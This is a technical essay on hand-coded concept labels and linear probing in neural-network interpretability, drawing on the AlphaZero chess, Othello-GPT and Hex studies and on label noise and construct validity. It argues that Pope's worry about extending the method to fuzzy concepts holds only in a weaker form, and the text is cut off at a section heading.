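# Hand-coded concept labels and the interpretability of neural networks in domains where concepts are fuzzy

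## Background: probes, concepts and labels

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside trained neural networks. This is hard because engineers specify how a network learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. One family of methods starts from concepts that people already have. A researcher chooses a concept, such as "this sentence is a question", collects inputs that do and do not fit it, and tests whether the numbers inside the network differ between the two groups. Each input needs a *concept label*, a value that records whether the concept is present, or how strongly.

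In chess, a computer program can supply the labels. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), co-written by the grandmaster Vladimir Kramnik, found many human chess concepts in the network of AlphaZero, a system that learned chess by playing against itself. The labels came from *hand-coded concepts*, which are human-written programs that compute a label from the position on the board.

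Quintin Pope shared the paper on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, on 23 November 2021 (the name and date come from *Interpretability (ML & AI)*, an index of posts on the related site LessWrong). He saw the result as a significant advance in interpreting reinforcement learning agents and became moderately more optimistic about interpretability in general. But he worried that the approach would be hard to extend to more realistic or fuzzier domains, where people cannot reliably hand-code the concepts. He added that the paper contained some results obtained without labels, though these were not its focus.

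A concept is *fuzzy* if nobody knows how to write a program whose labels competent people would accept. Whether a message is sarcastic or an answer is honest is fuzzy in this sense, while the rules of chess settle whether a king is in check. How much this fuzziness limits the method depends on what the labels are for.

### Activations and linear probes

A neural network processes an input in stages called layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another and passes it to the next layer. The list a layer produces for a particular input is the network's *activation* at that layer. In the chess study, an activation had 16,384 numbers. These numbers vary with the position, and they are the only information about it that the later layers receive.

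A single number from the list seldom has a clear meaning. Researchers have found individual units in language networks that track quotation marks, brackets or line length, but a network can also spread a concept over many units, an observation that Barez and colleagues trace back to the 1980s. A method for finding concepts should therefore be able to combine many numbers, and the simplest combination is a weighted sum.

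A *probe* is a small model that a researcher trains to predict the concept label from the activation, while the network itself stays fixed. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. If z is the activation, w the list of weights and b the constant, the probe computes

s = w·z + b = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b.

For a graded concept, such as the difference in material between the two players, the prediction is s itself. For a yes/no concept, the probe passes s through the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which maps any number to a probability between 0 and 1. A score of 0 gives a probability of one half, large positive scores give probabilities near 1, and large negative scores give probabilities near 0. Training adjusts w and b to make the predictions match the labels as closely as possible.

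Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the linear classifier probe under that name in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They attached probes to successive layers of image classifiers and found that the classes became steadily easier to separate with a linear rule in deeper layers. They regarded this as an indirect effect of training, which forces the classes to be linearly separable at the last layer. Probing spread through language research over the next few years. Barez and colleagues recount that researchers asked whether syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length could be extracted from a layer. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) compares probing to a neuroscience technique in which a linear classifier decodes from a brain scan what information the brain represents at a given moment.

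The probe is kept simple because a large, flexible one could compute the concept itself. If an early layer of a chess network still carries the whole position, a big enough probe could learn to run the chess program that made the labels, and its success would be evidence about the probe rather than the network. A linear probe can do very little computing, so when it succeeds, the network has probably done most of the computation needed to represent the concept in a convenient form. However, a linear probe misses concepts that a network stores nonlinearly.

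Even a linear probe can fit arbitrary labels when the activations have many dimensions. With 16,384 weights and a constant, it can perfectly separate positives from negatives in almost any set of up to 16,385 positions, even if the labels were assigned by coin toss. A perfect score on a training set this small is therefore no evidence that the activations encode the concept, so researchers train the probe on some of the labelled inputs and report how well it predicts the labels of the rest. That score will be inflated if the split puts nearly identical inputs on both sides, such as two chess positions one move apart or two sentences from the same paragraph.

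The held-out score also needs a baseline. If 95 inputs in 100 lack the concept, always predicting "no" is right 95% of the time. One stricter comparison that Barez and colleagues review is the control task, in which the researcher trains the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels and measures the gap between the two scores. A small gap suggests that the probe is good at memorising and that the network contributes little to its score.

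### Concept vectors

A linear probe has one weight for each number in the activation, so its weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. A direction that a researcher takes to represent a concept is called a *concept vector*. The simplest way to get one, which requires no training, is to subtract the mean activation over inputs that lack the concept from the mean activation over inputs that have it.

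Suppose a layer produces only two numbers and the concept is "the text is in French". Three French texts give the activations (3, 1), (5, 2) and (4, 3), whose mean is (4, 2). Three English texts give (1, 0), (2, 1) and (0, 2), whose mean is (1, 1). The concept vector is the difference between the means, (4, 2) − (1, 1) = (3, 1).

The same vector can serve as the weights of a probe. A natural choice of b makes the score zero halfway between the two means, at (2.5, 1.5). The weighted sum there is 3 × 2.5 + 1 × 1.5 = 9, so b = −9.

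| Text | Activation | Score, 3z₁ + z₂ − 9 |
|---|---|---|
| French | (3, 1) | 1 |
| French | (5, 2) | 8 |
| French | (4, 3) | 6 |
| English | (1, 0) | −6 |
| English | (2, 1) | −2 |
| English | (0, 2) | −7 |

All six scores fall on the correct side of zero. A new text with activation (4, 1) scores 4, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of about 0.98 that the text is French. A text with activation (1, 3) scores −3, which gives a probability of about 0.05.

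A probe trained on the same six texts may not have the weights (3, 1). Training finds weights that separate the groups, and it may give weight to a number only because that number helps cancel noise in another. The difference of means measures only how the two groups differ on average.

It records every such difference, including unintended ones. Suppose the three French texts were contracts, the English ones were chat messages, and the second number in the activation tracks formality. Then the 1 in (3, 1) comes from formality rather than language. This can't be detected from the arithmetic or from a held-out test on more French contracts and English chat messages. To detect it, someone would have to think of testing French chat messages and English contracts.

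### Steering

A researcher can also add a concept vector, usually multiplied by some strength, to the activation at one layer while the network is running. The remaining layers compute from the altered activation, and the researcher observes how the output changes. This is called *steering*. For example, adding (3, 1) to the English text's activation of (1, 0) gives (4, 1) and raises the score from −6 to 4. If the network then continues the text in French, the direction affects its behaviour, and if that French is stiff and contractual, the researcher has also found the flaw in the examples.

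*Steering GPT-2-XL by adding an activation vector* (LessWrong, May 2023) is an early demonstration of steering on a language model. If the steering is strong enough, the altered activation may be unlike any the network produces on its own, and the later layers' response to it is then weak evidence of how the network normally works.

### Concept bottleneck models

Researchers apply probes and steering to a network that is already trained, but they build a *concept bottleneck model* around named concepts from the start. The first stage of this classifier predicts the concepts from the input, and the second predicts the class from those concepts alone. A bird classifier of this kind would first estimate wing colour, beak shape and breast pattern from a photograph, then name the species from those estimates alone. A user can inspect the predicted concepts, correct one (such as changing the beak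 from "straight" to "hooked") and see whether the species changes. In its basic form the design needs a label for every concept during training, so mistakes in the labels directly affect the network's decisions, whereas with a probe they would only mislead the researcher.

### Three questions about a successful probe

There are three separate questions to ask when a probe scores well: whether information about the concept can be read from the activations, whether the network uses that information, and whether the label captures the concept that people meant. People often conflate these questions by saying that the network "has" the concept.

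Held-out accuracy, alongside a proper comparison, shows whether a probe can read information about a concept from a network's activations. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes a 2024 example from Bürger and colleagues, who collected a language model's activations as it processed true and false statements, then trained a linear classifier to predict which statements were true. After some processing of the activations, the classifier was right on 94% of a test set of unambiguous truths and lies, using layer 12 of Llama-3-8B. The activations evidently contain something that goes along with truth in those statements. A failure would have been much harder to interpret, because the information might have been absent or in a form that no linear rule can pick up, or there might have been too few examples.

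A probe's accuracy does not show whether the network uses the information, because a layer can carry information that no later layer draws on. *Understanding Large Language Models* takes such probes to show that the model is already determining the truth of a statement in its early to middle layers. The 94% does not establish this, since it could also come from a model that carries some correlate of truth and does nothing with it. The chess paper is more cautious and accepts that probing shows correlation and not causation, a limit that *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, another survey, lists among the method's main difficulties. To find out whether the network uses the information, a researcher has to intervene. The researcher can steer the network, or can remove the information from the activation and check whether the network's behaviour suffers, a method that Barez and colleagues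 cover under the name of amnesic probing.

Neither a probe's accuracy nor an intervention shows whether the labels are right. The labels that a researcher treats as correct when training and scoring a probe are called the *ground truth*, though some may be wrong. If a tenth of the yes/no labels are wrong at random, a probe that reads the concept perfectly will score only about 90%, and the score alone does not show whether the errors come from the probe or the labels.

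Systematic labelling errors are worse than random ones because they don't lower the probe's score. Suppose a researcher studying politeness labels every message containing "please" or "thank you" as polite. A probe can reach 100% accuracy by detecting those words, even on held-out messages, because the same rule labelled them. A furious "thank you for ruining my week" counts as polite in both the training and test data. Steering with the resulting vector might well produce more messages containing "thank you", which would look like a success.

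*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* therefore calls for carefully chosen data and well-defined concepts wherever people use probes. The chess paper treats how well a label matches the concept people have in mind as an open problem, even though the label in chess comes from a program that anyone can read, dispute and run on any number of positions. Pope worries about domains that lack such a program.

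## Concepts written as computer functions: the chess studies

AlphaZero's network never learned from human games, yet it plays at a superhuman level when combined with a search through possible continuations. If a probe can read king safety from the network's activations, the network must have learned the concept by playing chess. An image classifier trained on human labels, by contrast, may carry human concepts only because people put them in the training data.

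*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* defines a concept as a function that a person specifies in advance and that turns the network's input into a real number:

c : ℝᵈ → ℝ.

Here d is the number of entries in the input. The network receives the current position and the seven before it, encoded as 8 × 8 × 119 = 7,616 numbers. The paper's simplest example is the bishop pair:

c(input) = 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise.

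A program can compute this by checking the square under each of the player's bishops, and chess players would agree with its answer in every position. Mobility, another of the paper's examples, measures how freely one side's pieces can move compared with the other's, and a programmer has to decide how to count that. Both qualify as concepts because the definition includes any function of the position. Every position therefore gets a label, but the label may not match what players mean by the word.

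### Where the labels came from

Many of the labels came from Stockfish 8, a version of a leading chess program. Its hand-written evaluation function scores a position by adding sub-scores for features such as material, mobility and king safety. The researchers used these sub-scores and the total as 93 concepts, with separate versions for each side, for the difference between the sides, and for different phases of the game. They wrote another 116 concepts themselves, mostly simpler facts about forks, pins, captures and pawns.

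| Concept | What the program computes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Bishop pair | Whether a side has bishops on both colours of square | Custom |
| Material (simple) | Pawns + 3 × knights + 3 × bishops + 5 × rooks + 9 × queens | Custom |
| Mate threat | Whether the opponent could give checkmate at once if it were their turn | Custom |
| King safety | A score based on attacks near the king, the pawns sheltering it and other features | Stockfish 8 |
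| Threats | A score for undefended pieces, pawn advances that attack a bigger piece, and similar dangers | Stockfish 8 |
| Total | The evaluation of the whole position | Stockfish 8 |

A few of the custom labels don't fit the definition. They mark whether the next move in the recorded game was a capture on a given square, which depends on the human player's choice as well as on the position.

### Training the probes

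The researchers drew 100,000 games at random from the ChessBase archive of human games, computed the labels and activations for every position, and removed duplicates. For each graded concept they sampled 100,000 positions for training, 30,000 for validation and 30,000 for testing. For yes/no concepts they balanced positives and negatives, which left less data for rare concepts, though never fewer than 50,363 training positions.

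They split the data by position rather than by game, so one position from a game could be in the training set and another in the test set. This probably inflated the scores very little, because the 100,000 training positions came from 100,000 games, about one per game, and few test positions would have had a close neighbour in the training set.

For a graded concept, training looks for the weights w and constant b that minimise

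(1/N) Σₙ (w·zₙ + b − cₙ)² + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |b|),

where N is the number of training positions, zₙ is the activation for position n and cₙ is its label. The first part is the mean squared error of the predictions. The second is an L1 penalty, which charges the probe for the absolute size of its weights at a rate λ. For a yes/no concept, the prediction passes through the sigmoid function before the comparison with the label.

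The penalty makes most of the weights exactly zero. If λ is 0.01, raising a weight from 0 to 0.5 adds 0.005 to the penalty, so it is worth doing only if it lowers the mean squared error by more than 0.005. Numbers in the activation that would help less get no weight, and the finished probe uses a small fraction of the 16,384. This makes memorising harder, but it can also cause the probe to miss information that is spread over the board. The researchers imagine 64 numbers, one per square, that mark where the player can capture a queen. Queens are open to capture more often on some squares than on others, so a strict penalty might leave weights only on the common squares. The probe would then miss captures elsewhere even though the network had marked them all.

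The score for a graded concept is

r² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences between the labels and their mean).

A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always predicts the mean scores 0. For yes/no concepts, the researchers doubled the accuracy and subtracted 1, so 90% accuracy gives 0.8 and guessing gives 0. They trained a probe for every concept at each of the network's 20 layers and at many checkpoints (copies of the network saved during training). The results show roughly when in training a concept becomes readable, and at which layer.

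### Two controls

The researchers also trained probes on the raw input. Each concept is defined as a function of the input, so the input already contains everything needed to compute it, and no layer can add information. But a layer can rearrange the information so that a weighted sum can detect the concept. For example, whether a king faces mate in one depends on how the pieces combine, which a weighted sum over piece positions captures badly. If a probe does much better on the activations than on the input, the network has done some of this rearranging.

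The other control replaced the labels with random numbers, which no probe should be able to predict for new positions. Hammersborg and Strümke (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, applied the same probing method to networks that play on 4×5 and 6×6 boards. Their probes scored about zero on random labels at every layer.

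Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) used a more demanding control in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, a study of Hex, a game in which each player tries to build a chain of pieces across the board. They moved the contents of every cell to another cell, using the same rearrangement for every board. The shuffled boards carry the same information as the originals, but their patterns mean nothing in Hex. They ran the shuffled boards through the network, trained probes on the results and subtracted these probes' accuracy from that of the ordinary probes. The difference measures how much the network's processing of real Hex patterns helps the probe.

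### What the probes found in AlphaZero

The probe for Stockfish's total score reached an r² above 0.75 after 10 layers, from 64,000 training steps onward, which means its squared error was less than a quarter of what always guessing the mean would give. Its r² was very low early in training, began to climb substantially after 16,000 steps, and levelled off at 128,000 of the million steps.

Probe accuracy for many other concepts began to improve at around 32,000 steps, close to when the network's choice of opening moves changed quickly. Probes for mate threats and for the chance to capture a queen became accurate, and accuracy for mate threats kept rising through the layers. For such a probe to work, the activations have to reflect the opponent's possible next moves. A second training run from a different random start gave matching results.

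In well-trained networks, the scores for threats, material difference and Stockfish's "imbalance" (a comparison of the two sides' mix of pieces) peaked in an early layer and then dropped sharply. The later layers may have used the information and discarded it, or stored it in a form that a linear probe cannot read. A researcher who probed only the last layer could have concluded that the network lacked these concepts.

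Other concepts stayed hard to predict everywhere. Even the best score for the number of a player's pawns on squares of the same colour as the player's only bishop was low, and a few concepts stayed near zero throughout. Many of these concerned pawns. The researchers suspect that the L1 penalty lowered the scores, since there are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces and the information may be spread more thinly. None of these failures came from fuzziness, because the pawns can be counted exactly. Hammersborg and Strümke also got a surprising result on the 4×5 board, where a probe for "the player is in check" scored poorly throughout training even though the network learned to draw almost every game, the correct result with best play.

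The AlphaZero researchers tried to predict the network's estimate of who would win from the concept values alone. Material became a useful predictor at about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility from about 32,000. When the only predictors were the differences in piece counts, the fitted piece values settled close to those that beginners learn. This analysis used the network's output, not its activations, and like the probes it measures only correlation.

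Kramnik compared the networks without using the programs. Before seeing the measurements, he reviewed 100 games between the network at 32,000 steps and the network at 64,000, and he thought the main difference was their understanding of king safety in imbalanced positions. This fits the timing in the regression. It is one expert's impression and he did not count examples, but it is some evidence that Stockfish's king-safety score is related to what a strong player means by the term.

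### Why chess suited the method

Labelling 100,000 positions for all 209 concepts takes 20.9 million values, and a person who spent ten seconds on each would need about 58,000 hours. A program can do it in far less time. It can also search millions of positions for rare cases, and it can label newly generated positions where no archive of games exists. Hammersborg and Strümke had no archive for their small boards, so they collected 250,000 positive and 250,000 negative positions for each concept from games between versions of their own networks.

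The labels are also exact, in the sense that the program's output defines the concept. The same position always gets the same label, with no variation from annotators' fatigue or disagreement. Researchers can therefore compare scores between layers and checkpoints knowing that only the activations have changed.

A program can define a concept exactly and still define it wrongly. The AlphaZero paper describes "double pawn" as true when a file (a column of the board) contains one or more pawns of a colour, but players call pawns doubled only when at least two of the same colour share a file. The mistake may be only in the description, and reading the code would show whether the program makes it too.

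Hand-coding also restricts the search to concepts that someone has thought of. The AlphaZero researchers therefore also used matrix factorisation to examine the activations without labels. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) later extracted new concepts from AlphaZero and tested whether four grandmasters could learn them.

### Judgement inside the labels

Chess has exact rules, but many chess concepts are partly a matter of opinion. Stockfish's "threats" score, for example, combines facts, such as whether a pawn can attack a rook next move, with its programmers' judgements about how much each fact should count. The probe for threats scored fairly low. The network might not compute the threats, it might weigh them differently from Stockfish, or it might hold the information in a form that the sparse linear probe handles badly. The researchers favour the last two explanations because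 probes for specific threats, such as a queen capture, did well.

The researchers accept that Stockfish 8 is an arbitrary standard. Another engine, another version of Stockfish or a grandmaster would score many positions differently. They chose version 8 because others had already compared its play with AlphaZero's in detail. In 2020, Stockfish's developers made a small neural network the main evaluator in version 12, in place of the evaluation function behind these labels. But *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of another chess network, still takes its concepts from Stockfish 8 so that its results are comparable with the AlphaZero study and make sense to chess players. Stockfish has also become much stronger. *PAWN* (2026) gives the original version an estimated rating of 2747 and Stockfish 18 a rating of 3692. With that gap, the original would be expected to win none of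 100 games.

Stockfish 14.1 can evaluate a position with either its neural network or the older hand-written function, which allows a direct test of how well the old labels account for the network's evaluations. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, compared the two evaluations on 100,000 positions. A weighted sum of the hand-written concepts explained less than half of the variation in the network's evaluations, although the concepts add up to the hand-written evaluation by design.

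The hand-coded king safety concept helped much more in predicting the hand-written evaluation than in predicting the network's. Averaged over combinations of the other concepts, it added 0.086 to the r² for the hand-written evaluation and 0.019 for the network's. Pálsson and Björnsson looked through positions in which the two evaluators favoured opposite sides. They found that the hand-written function often exaggerated the danger when a queen or rook could attack the king immediately, and that the network was more realistic. They concluded that the network evaluates king safety in a different and better way. This conclusion is tentative, because they inspected the positions by eye and did not count how often each evaluator was right. If they are right, the low figure for the network reflects a weakness in the hand-coded label more than a neglect of king safety by the network.

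### Learning from the probe's mistakes

The AlphaZero researchers found that a probe's errors can also show where the label and the network differ. They selected the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score, at layer 10 of the fully trained network, had errors beyond the 99.95th percentile. In 12 of these positions, the probe's prediction was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen.

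The probe's prediction and the label differ because the two programs search differently. Suppose Black has just taken White's queen and White is about to take Black's in return. For one move, White is a queen down. Stockfish searches through such exchanges before relying on a score, so its evaluation function does not need to allow for the coming capture. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through the exchange, so its network is more useful if its evaluation takes the next capture into account. The probe appears to have picked up that allowance from the network's activations, so its prediction was higher for White than the label.

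This was the first combination of concept, layer and checkpoint that the researchers tried, and they did not adjust the cutoff to make the result more compelling. They still think the case is exceptional and that large errors will often mean only that the probe has failed. To tell whether it has, someone has to look at the positions and recognise what they share. In these 12, any chess player could see that the queen could be captured.

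### Othello: exact labels in the wrong form

A linear probe can do poorly even when the label is exact and the network contains the information. Researchers found this with Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board and flip any enemy discs they trap between their own.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network called Othello-GPT to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They then tested whether its activations encoded the board, labelling every square as black, white or empty. These labels involve no judgement, since a simple program can compute them by replaying the moves. Linear probes still got at least 20% of the squares wrong at every layer, only slightly better than probes on an untrained network. Small nonlinear probes reduced the error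 to 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labelled each disc as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, instead of by colour. In their measurements, linear probes scored about 75% with the colour labels and 99.6% with the new ones. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports similar results, from 90.8% to 99.5% depending on the layer.

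Both sets of labels describe the same board, and anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one into the other. However, a weighted sum cannot do this conversion. Let m be 1 for a disc owned by the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is.

| Player to move | Owner of the disc | m | t | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Player to move | 1 | 1 | Black |
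| Black | Opponent | −1 | 1 | White |
| White | Player to move | 1 | −1 | White |
| White | Opponent | −1 | −1 | Black |

A linear probe on m and t computes a score pm + qt + b, which must be positive for black discs and negative for white. The two black rows require p + q + b > 0 and −p − q + b > 0, and adding these gives b > 0. The two white rows require −p + q + b < 0 and p − q + b < 0, and adding these gives b < 0. No choice of p, q and b satisfies both conditions. A nonlinear probe can recover the colour because it can compute the product of m and t, which is the colour.

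The score of about 75% is consistent with this account. Discs cover roughly half the board on average over a game, so a probe that identified every empty square but assigned disc colours at random would be about 75% accurate.

Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network uses the directions they had found by adding them to its activations. In 1,000 test cases they flipped a disc from "yours" to "mine" or the reverse, then compared the moves the network predicted with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of wrong or missing moves was 0.10, versus 2.72 when they left the activations unchanged. The network's predictions therefore depend on the representation the new labels describe.

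AlphaZero's designers had avoided this problem by always presenting the board from the side of the player to move, so the chess researchers labelled concepts as "mine" and "opponent's". Othello-GPT received only a list of moves, so researchers could not tell from its design which point of view to use. Even the improved labels may not be final. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that separate probes for each square do not treat square and colour as distinct concepts, and uses a probe that represents both.

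### Confounders

A high score can also mislead. The probe may be detecting a *confounder*, a feature that correlates with the concept in the data, as formality did with French in the example of contracts and chat messages. No r² threshold guarantees that a concept is present.

The usual remedy is to change the concept and keep everything else the same, but chess concepts are hard to separate. Suppose Black's queen stands between Black's king and a white rook that can capture the queen. Moving the queen aside makes "White can capture the queen" false, but it also puts Black in check. The researchers could instead steer the network, as Nanda and colleagues did in Othello, though they warn that this may push the activations too far from normal.

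Lovering and colleagues used both probes and behavioural tests to study a network that plays Hex. Their concepts were nine small patterns of pieces, such as the bridge, in which two pieces have two empty cells between them and can connect through either. A program made 2,500 boards per concept by placing the pattern on an empty board, or scattering its pieces for negative examples, and adding random enemy pieces. For the behavioural tests, the researchers built boards on which the network, using its search, had to complete the pattern or lose. By the end of training, it could use every pattern tested this way to win.

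The system did less well with dead cells, which a player should leave empty because they cannot affect the result, no matter who fills them. Probes for dead cells were less accurate, and at the end of training the system still played in them in 25% of the tests. The researchers suggest that training gave it little reason to avoid a wasted move that leaves the result unchanged.

The successful tests also have a confounder, which Lovering and colleagues acknowledge. On every board where the network had to complete a pattern, the opponent was also about to win, so the network could have passed through a general habit of blocking the opponent's chain. The results differed between patterns, which suggests that the patterns matter too. But the researchers did not check whether the network misplays a pattern on the same boards where its activations do not reflect it.

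## Why the chess method may fail where concepts are fuzzy

Pope put his worry briefly. Spelled out, it is an argument with four premises:

1. A probe result is only as informative as the labels that researchers use to train and score the probe.
2. In chess, programs supply those labels.
3. For many concepts that matter outside games, no such program exists.
4. Human annotators cannot supply equally reliable labels at the scale the method needs.

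Therefore the method will not carry over from chess to those concepts.

The conclusion does not quite follow, because labels might come from somewhere other than a program or a human annotator, and a probe might work well enough with labels less reliable than those in chess. Pope claimed only that the extension would be hard, and the premises, if true, support that weaker conclusion well.

### Random and systematic label errors

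Suppose a probe for a yes/no concept gives the correct answer on a fraction a of all inputs, and a fraction η (the Greek letter eta) of the labels are wrong. Suppose also that the labelling errors are random, in the sense that they are independent of the probe's errors: a label is no more likely to be wrong where the probe is wrong. The researcher cannot see the correct answers, only how often the probe and the label agree. They agree when both are right, which has probability a(1 − η). They also agree when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − a)η, because a yes/no question has only one wrong answer. So

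measured accuracy = a(1 − η) + (1 − a)η.

With a = 0.95 and η = 0.10, this is 0.855 + 0.005 = 0.86. A probe with a true accuracy of 0.86 would get the same score on error-free labels.

A researcher who can estimate the label error rate η, for instance by asking experts to recheck a sample, can calculate a probe's true accuracy a from its measured accuracy m. The formula is a = (m − η)/(1 − 2η), which here gives (0.86 − 0.10)/0.80 = 0.95. Even without this correction, a better probe still gets a higher score as long as η is below one half. However, the gap between two probes is multiplied by 1 − 2η, so a true difference of ten percentage points here looks like eight.

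Human raters seldom miss a concept exactly as often as they wrongly flag it. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) uses a more general model of noise, in which the chance of each wrong label depends on the input's true class. Suppose 20% of comments are toxic, and raters miss 30% of those and wrongly flag 5% of the rest. The overall error rate is then 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10. The formula above still holds if the probe is equally accurate on toxic and non-toxic comments.

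All this counts against the first premise, at least if it means that a probe can't be more accurate than its labels. In the example, the labels are 90% accurate and the probe is 95% accurate. Training can produce such a probe because random errors have no pattern to learn, so they largely cancel out with enough examples.

Label errors do more harm when they follow a pattern. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) tested this on a small classifier that chooses one of several answers to a question about a message. If 3.5% of the labels were wrong and the errors were spread evenly over the other answers, the classifier would lose about 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. If the errors instead replaced each answer with the one people or models most easily confuse it with, it would lose about 1.3 points. The classifier was not a probe, and both figures are interpolated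 between a clean run and noisier ones. The 3.5% rate is realistic, though, since an independent labelling model disagreed with the official labels on 37 of 1,065 test items.

In the extreme case, the errors follow a simple rule, as they did when "please" and "thank you" decided which messages counted as polite. Suppose raters mark a comment as toxic whenever it contains a swear word and never otherwise, and 1,000 comments divide like this:

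| | Contains a swear word | No swear word |
|---|---|---|
| Really toxic | 100 | 100 |
| Not toxic | 100 | 700 |

The raters are wrong about 100 friendly comments with swearing and 100 toxic ones without it. A probe that detects swearing matches every label and scores 1.00, although it is right about toxicity in only 800 of the 1,000 comments. A probe that detects toxicity perfectly scores 0.80. The formula predicts 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 for the swearing probe, but it fails because the probe and the raters make errors on the same comments. The swearing probe therefore ranks above the perfect toxicity probe, and more labels from the same raters would not correct this.

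*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) uses people's heights to illustrate the difference between random and systematic error. Each ruler reading is the true height plus a small error, and if the errors are as often positive as negative, the average of many readings approaches the true height. But the paper also cites research which found that both men and women exaggerate their heights on dating websites, and that men do so more often and by more. Averaging thousands of profiles would not remove this exaggeration, which would also distort any comparison between men and women.

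### Construct validity

Social scientists have long measured things they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence or political ideology. They call such a thing a *construct* and the procedure for measuring it an *operationalisation*. *Construct validity* is the extent to which a measurement captures the construct it is meant to measure. Income, for example, is a common measure of socioeconomic status, but it leaves out wealth, education and occupation. Jacobs and Wallach argue that computer scientists tend to treat the construct and its measurement as the same thing, which makes a mismatch hard to notice.

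A probing study measures the concept twice, with the label and with the probe's score, and both measurements are open to question. The two can agree closely even if both measure something else, such as swearing.

No single test establishes construct validity. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which examines the use of language models as judges, lists several kinds of evidence for it, taken from Jacobs and Wallach. *Content validity* means that the measurement covers every relevant aspect of the construct. The swearing labels lack it because they leave out politely worded threats. *Convergent validity* means that the measurement correlates with other measurements of the same construct. The swearing labels might pass this test, because half of the toxic comments in the table contain swear words, compared with an eighth of the others. *Discriminant validity* means that the measurement isn't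 picking up a different construct, and the labels fail this test completely. Researchers can also check whether a measurement predicts what it should, such as which comments lead people to leave a forum.

Held-out accuracy provides little discriminant evidence, even when all the labels are right. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, shows this with a small construction. Let T be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if it complains about it, and let N be the same for the food. One probe's score is T. Another's is T + αN, where α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, the scores are:

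| Service | Food | T | T + 0.5N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 1 | 1.5 |
| Good | Bad | 1 | 1 |
| Bad | Good | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bad | Bad | 0 | 0 |

Both probes score every review with good service higher than every review with bad service, so both have an AUROC of 1. (AUROC, a common measure of accuracy, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one.) But rewriting only the sentence about the food changes the second probe's "service" score.

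Klein then looked for this effect in two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Klein chose training reviews so that opinions of the service and the food matched 90% of the time. Klein then took the linear probes for service whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to that of the best probe, and tested them on reviews that people had edited to reverse only the opinion of the food. Depending on the probe, the edits moved the service score by 54% to 83% of the average gap between good and bad service in Qwen, and by 25% to 63% in Gemma. Gender similarly affected probes that distinguished surgeons from nurses in short biographies. Changing the pronouns, first name and other gendered words moved the score in Qwen by 9% to 42% of the gap between the professions.

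The training sample caused most of this. In ordinary product reviews, writers refer to themselves about equally often whether they are pleased or not. Klein picked a sample in which self-reference and negative sentiment went together 90% of the time, and the sentiment probes became sensitive to words like "I" and "my". When the concept and the confounder were uncorrelated in the sample, the average shift nearly disappeared in three of the four settings and shrank in the restaurant reviews.

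The first premise is therefore incomplete, because researchers need both correct labels and inputs where only one of the concept and its confounder is present. Klein's partial remedy was to choose the probe that did best on such inputs. This reduced sensitivity to the confounder wherever the usual choice of probe was sensitive to it, with an average AUROC loss of at most 0.012. But the researcher must first think of the confounder and label it, and a confounder such as politeness or sarcasm may be as fuzzy as the concept. Klein's measurements are also limited because the two language models used to filter out bad edits had only poor to moderate agreement.

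### Chess labels are less certain than they look

Programs supply the labels in chess, which can make chess concepts seem sharper than they are. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* remarks that players developed many complex concepts over centuries, and that these often cannot be expressed simply in terms of features of the position. Chess engines contain these concepts at least in a simplified form that is easy to compute. So for king safety, the researchers had a program that stood in for a fuzzy concept.

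A program's consistency removes random error but not systematic error. Jacobs and Wallach describe a case that Human Rights Watch reported from the British benefits system. The system calculated a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages received during a one-month period that began when the person applied. Somebody who earned £1,000 a month and was paid on 30 March and 29 April could have both payments counted in one period. The program would then calculate the benefit as if the person earned £2,000 a month. Repeating the calculation would give the same wrong result, because the arithmetic itself was correct.

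This weakens the contrast the argument depends on. If the AlphaZero study produced useful results about king safety with a debatable label, other domains may not need perfect labels either. A defender of the argument can reply that chess also has many undisputed concepts, such as the bishop pair, and that researchers can test their probes on these before they trust a result about king safety. Language has a few undisputed concepts too, such as sentence length, but they have less in common with honesty or fairness than the bishop pair has with king safety.

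### Five reasons why no program exists

People may be unable to write an acceptable program for a concept for quite different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason.

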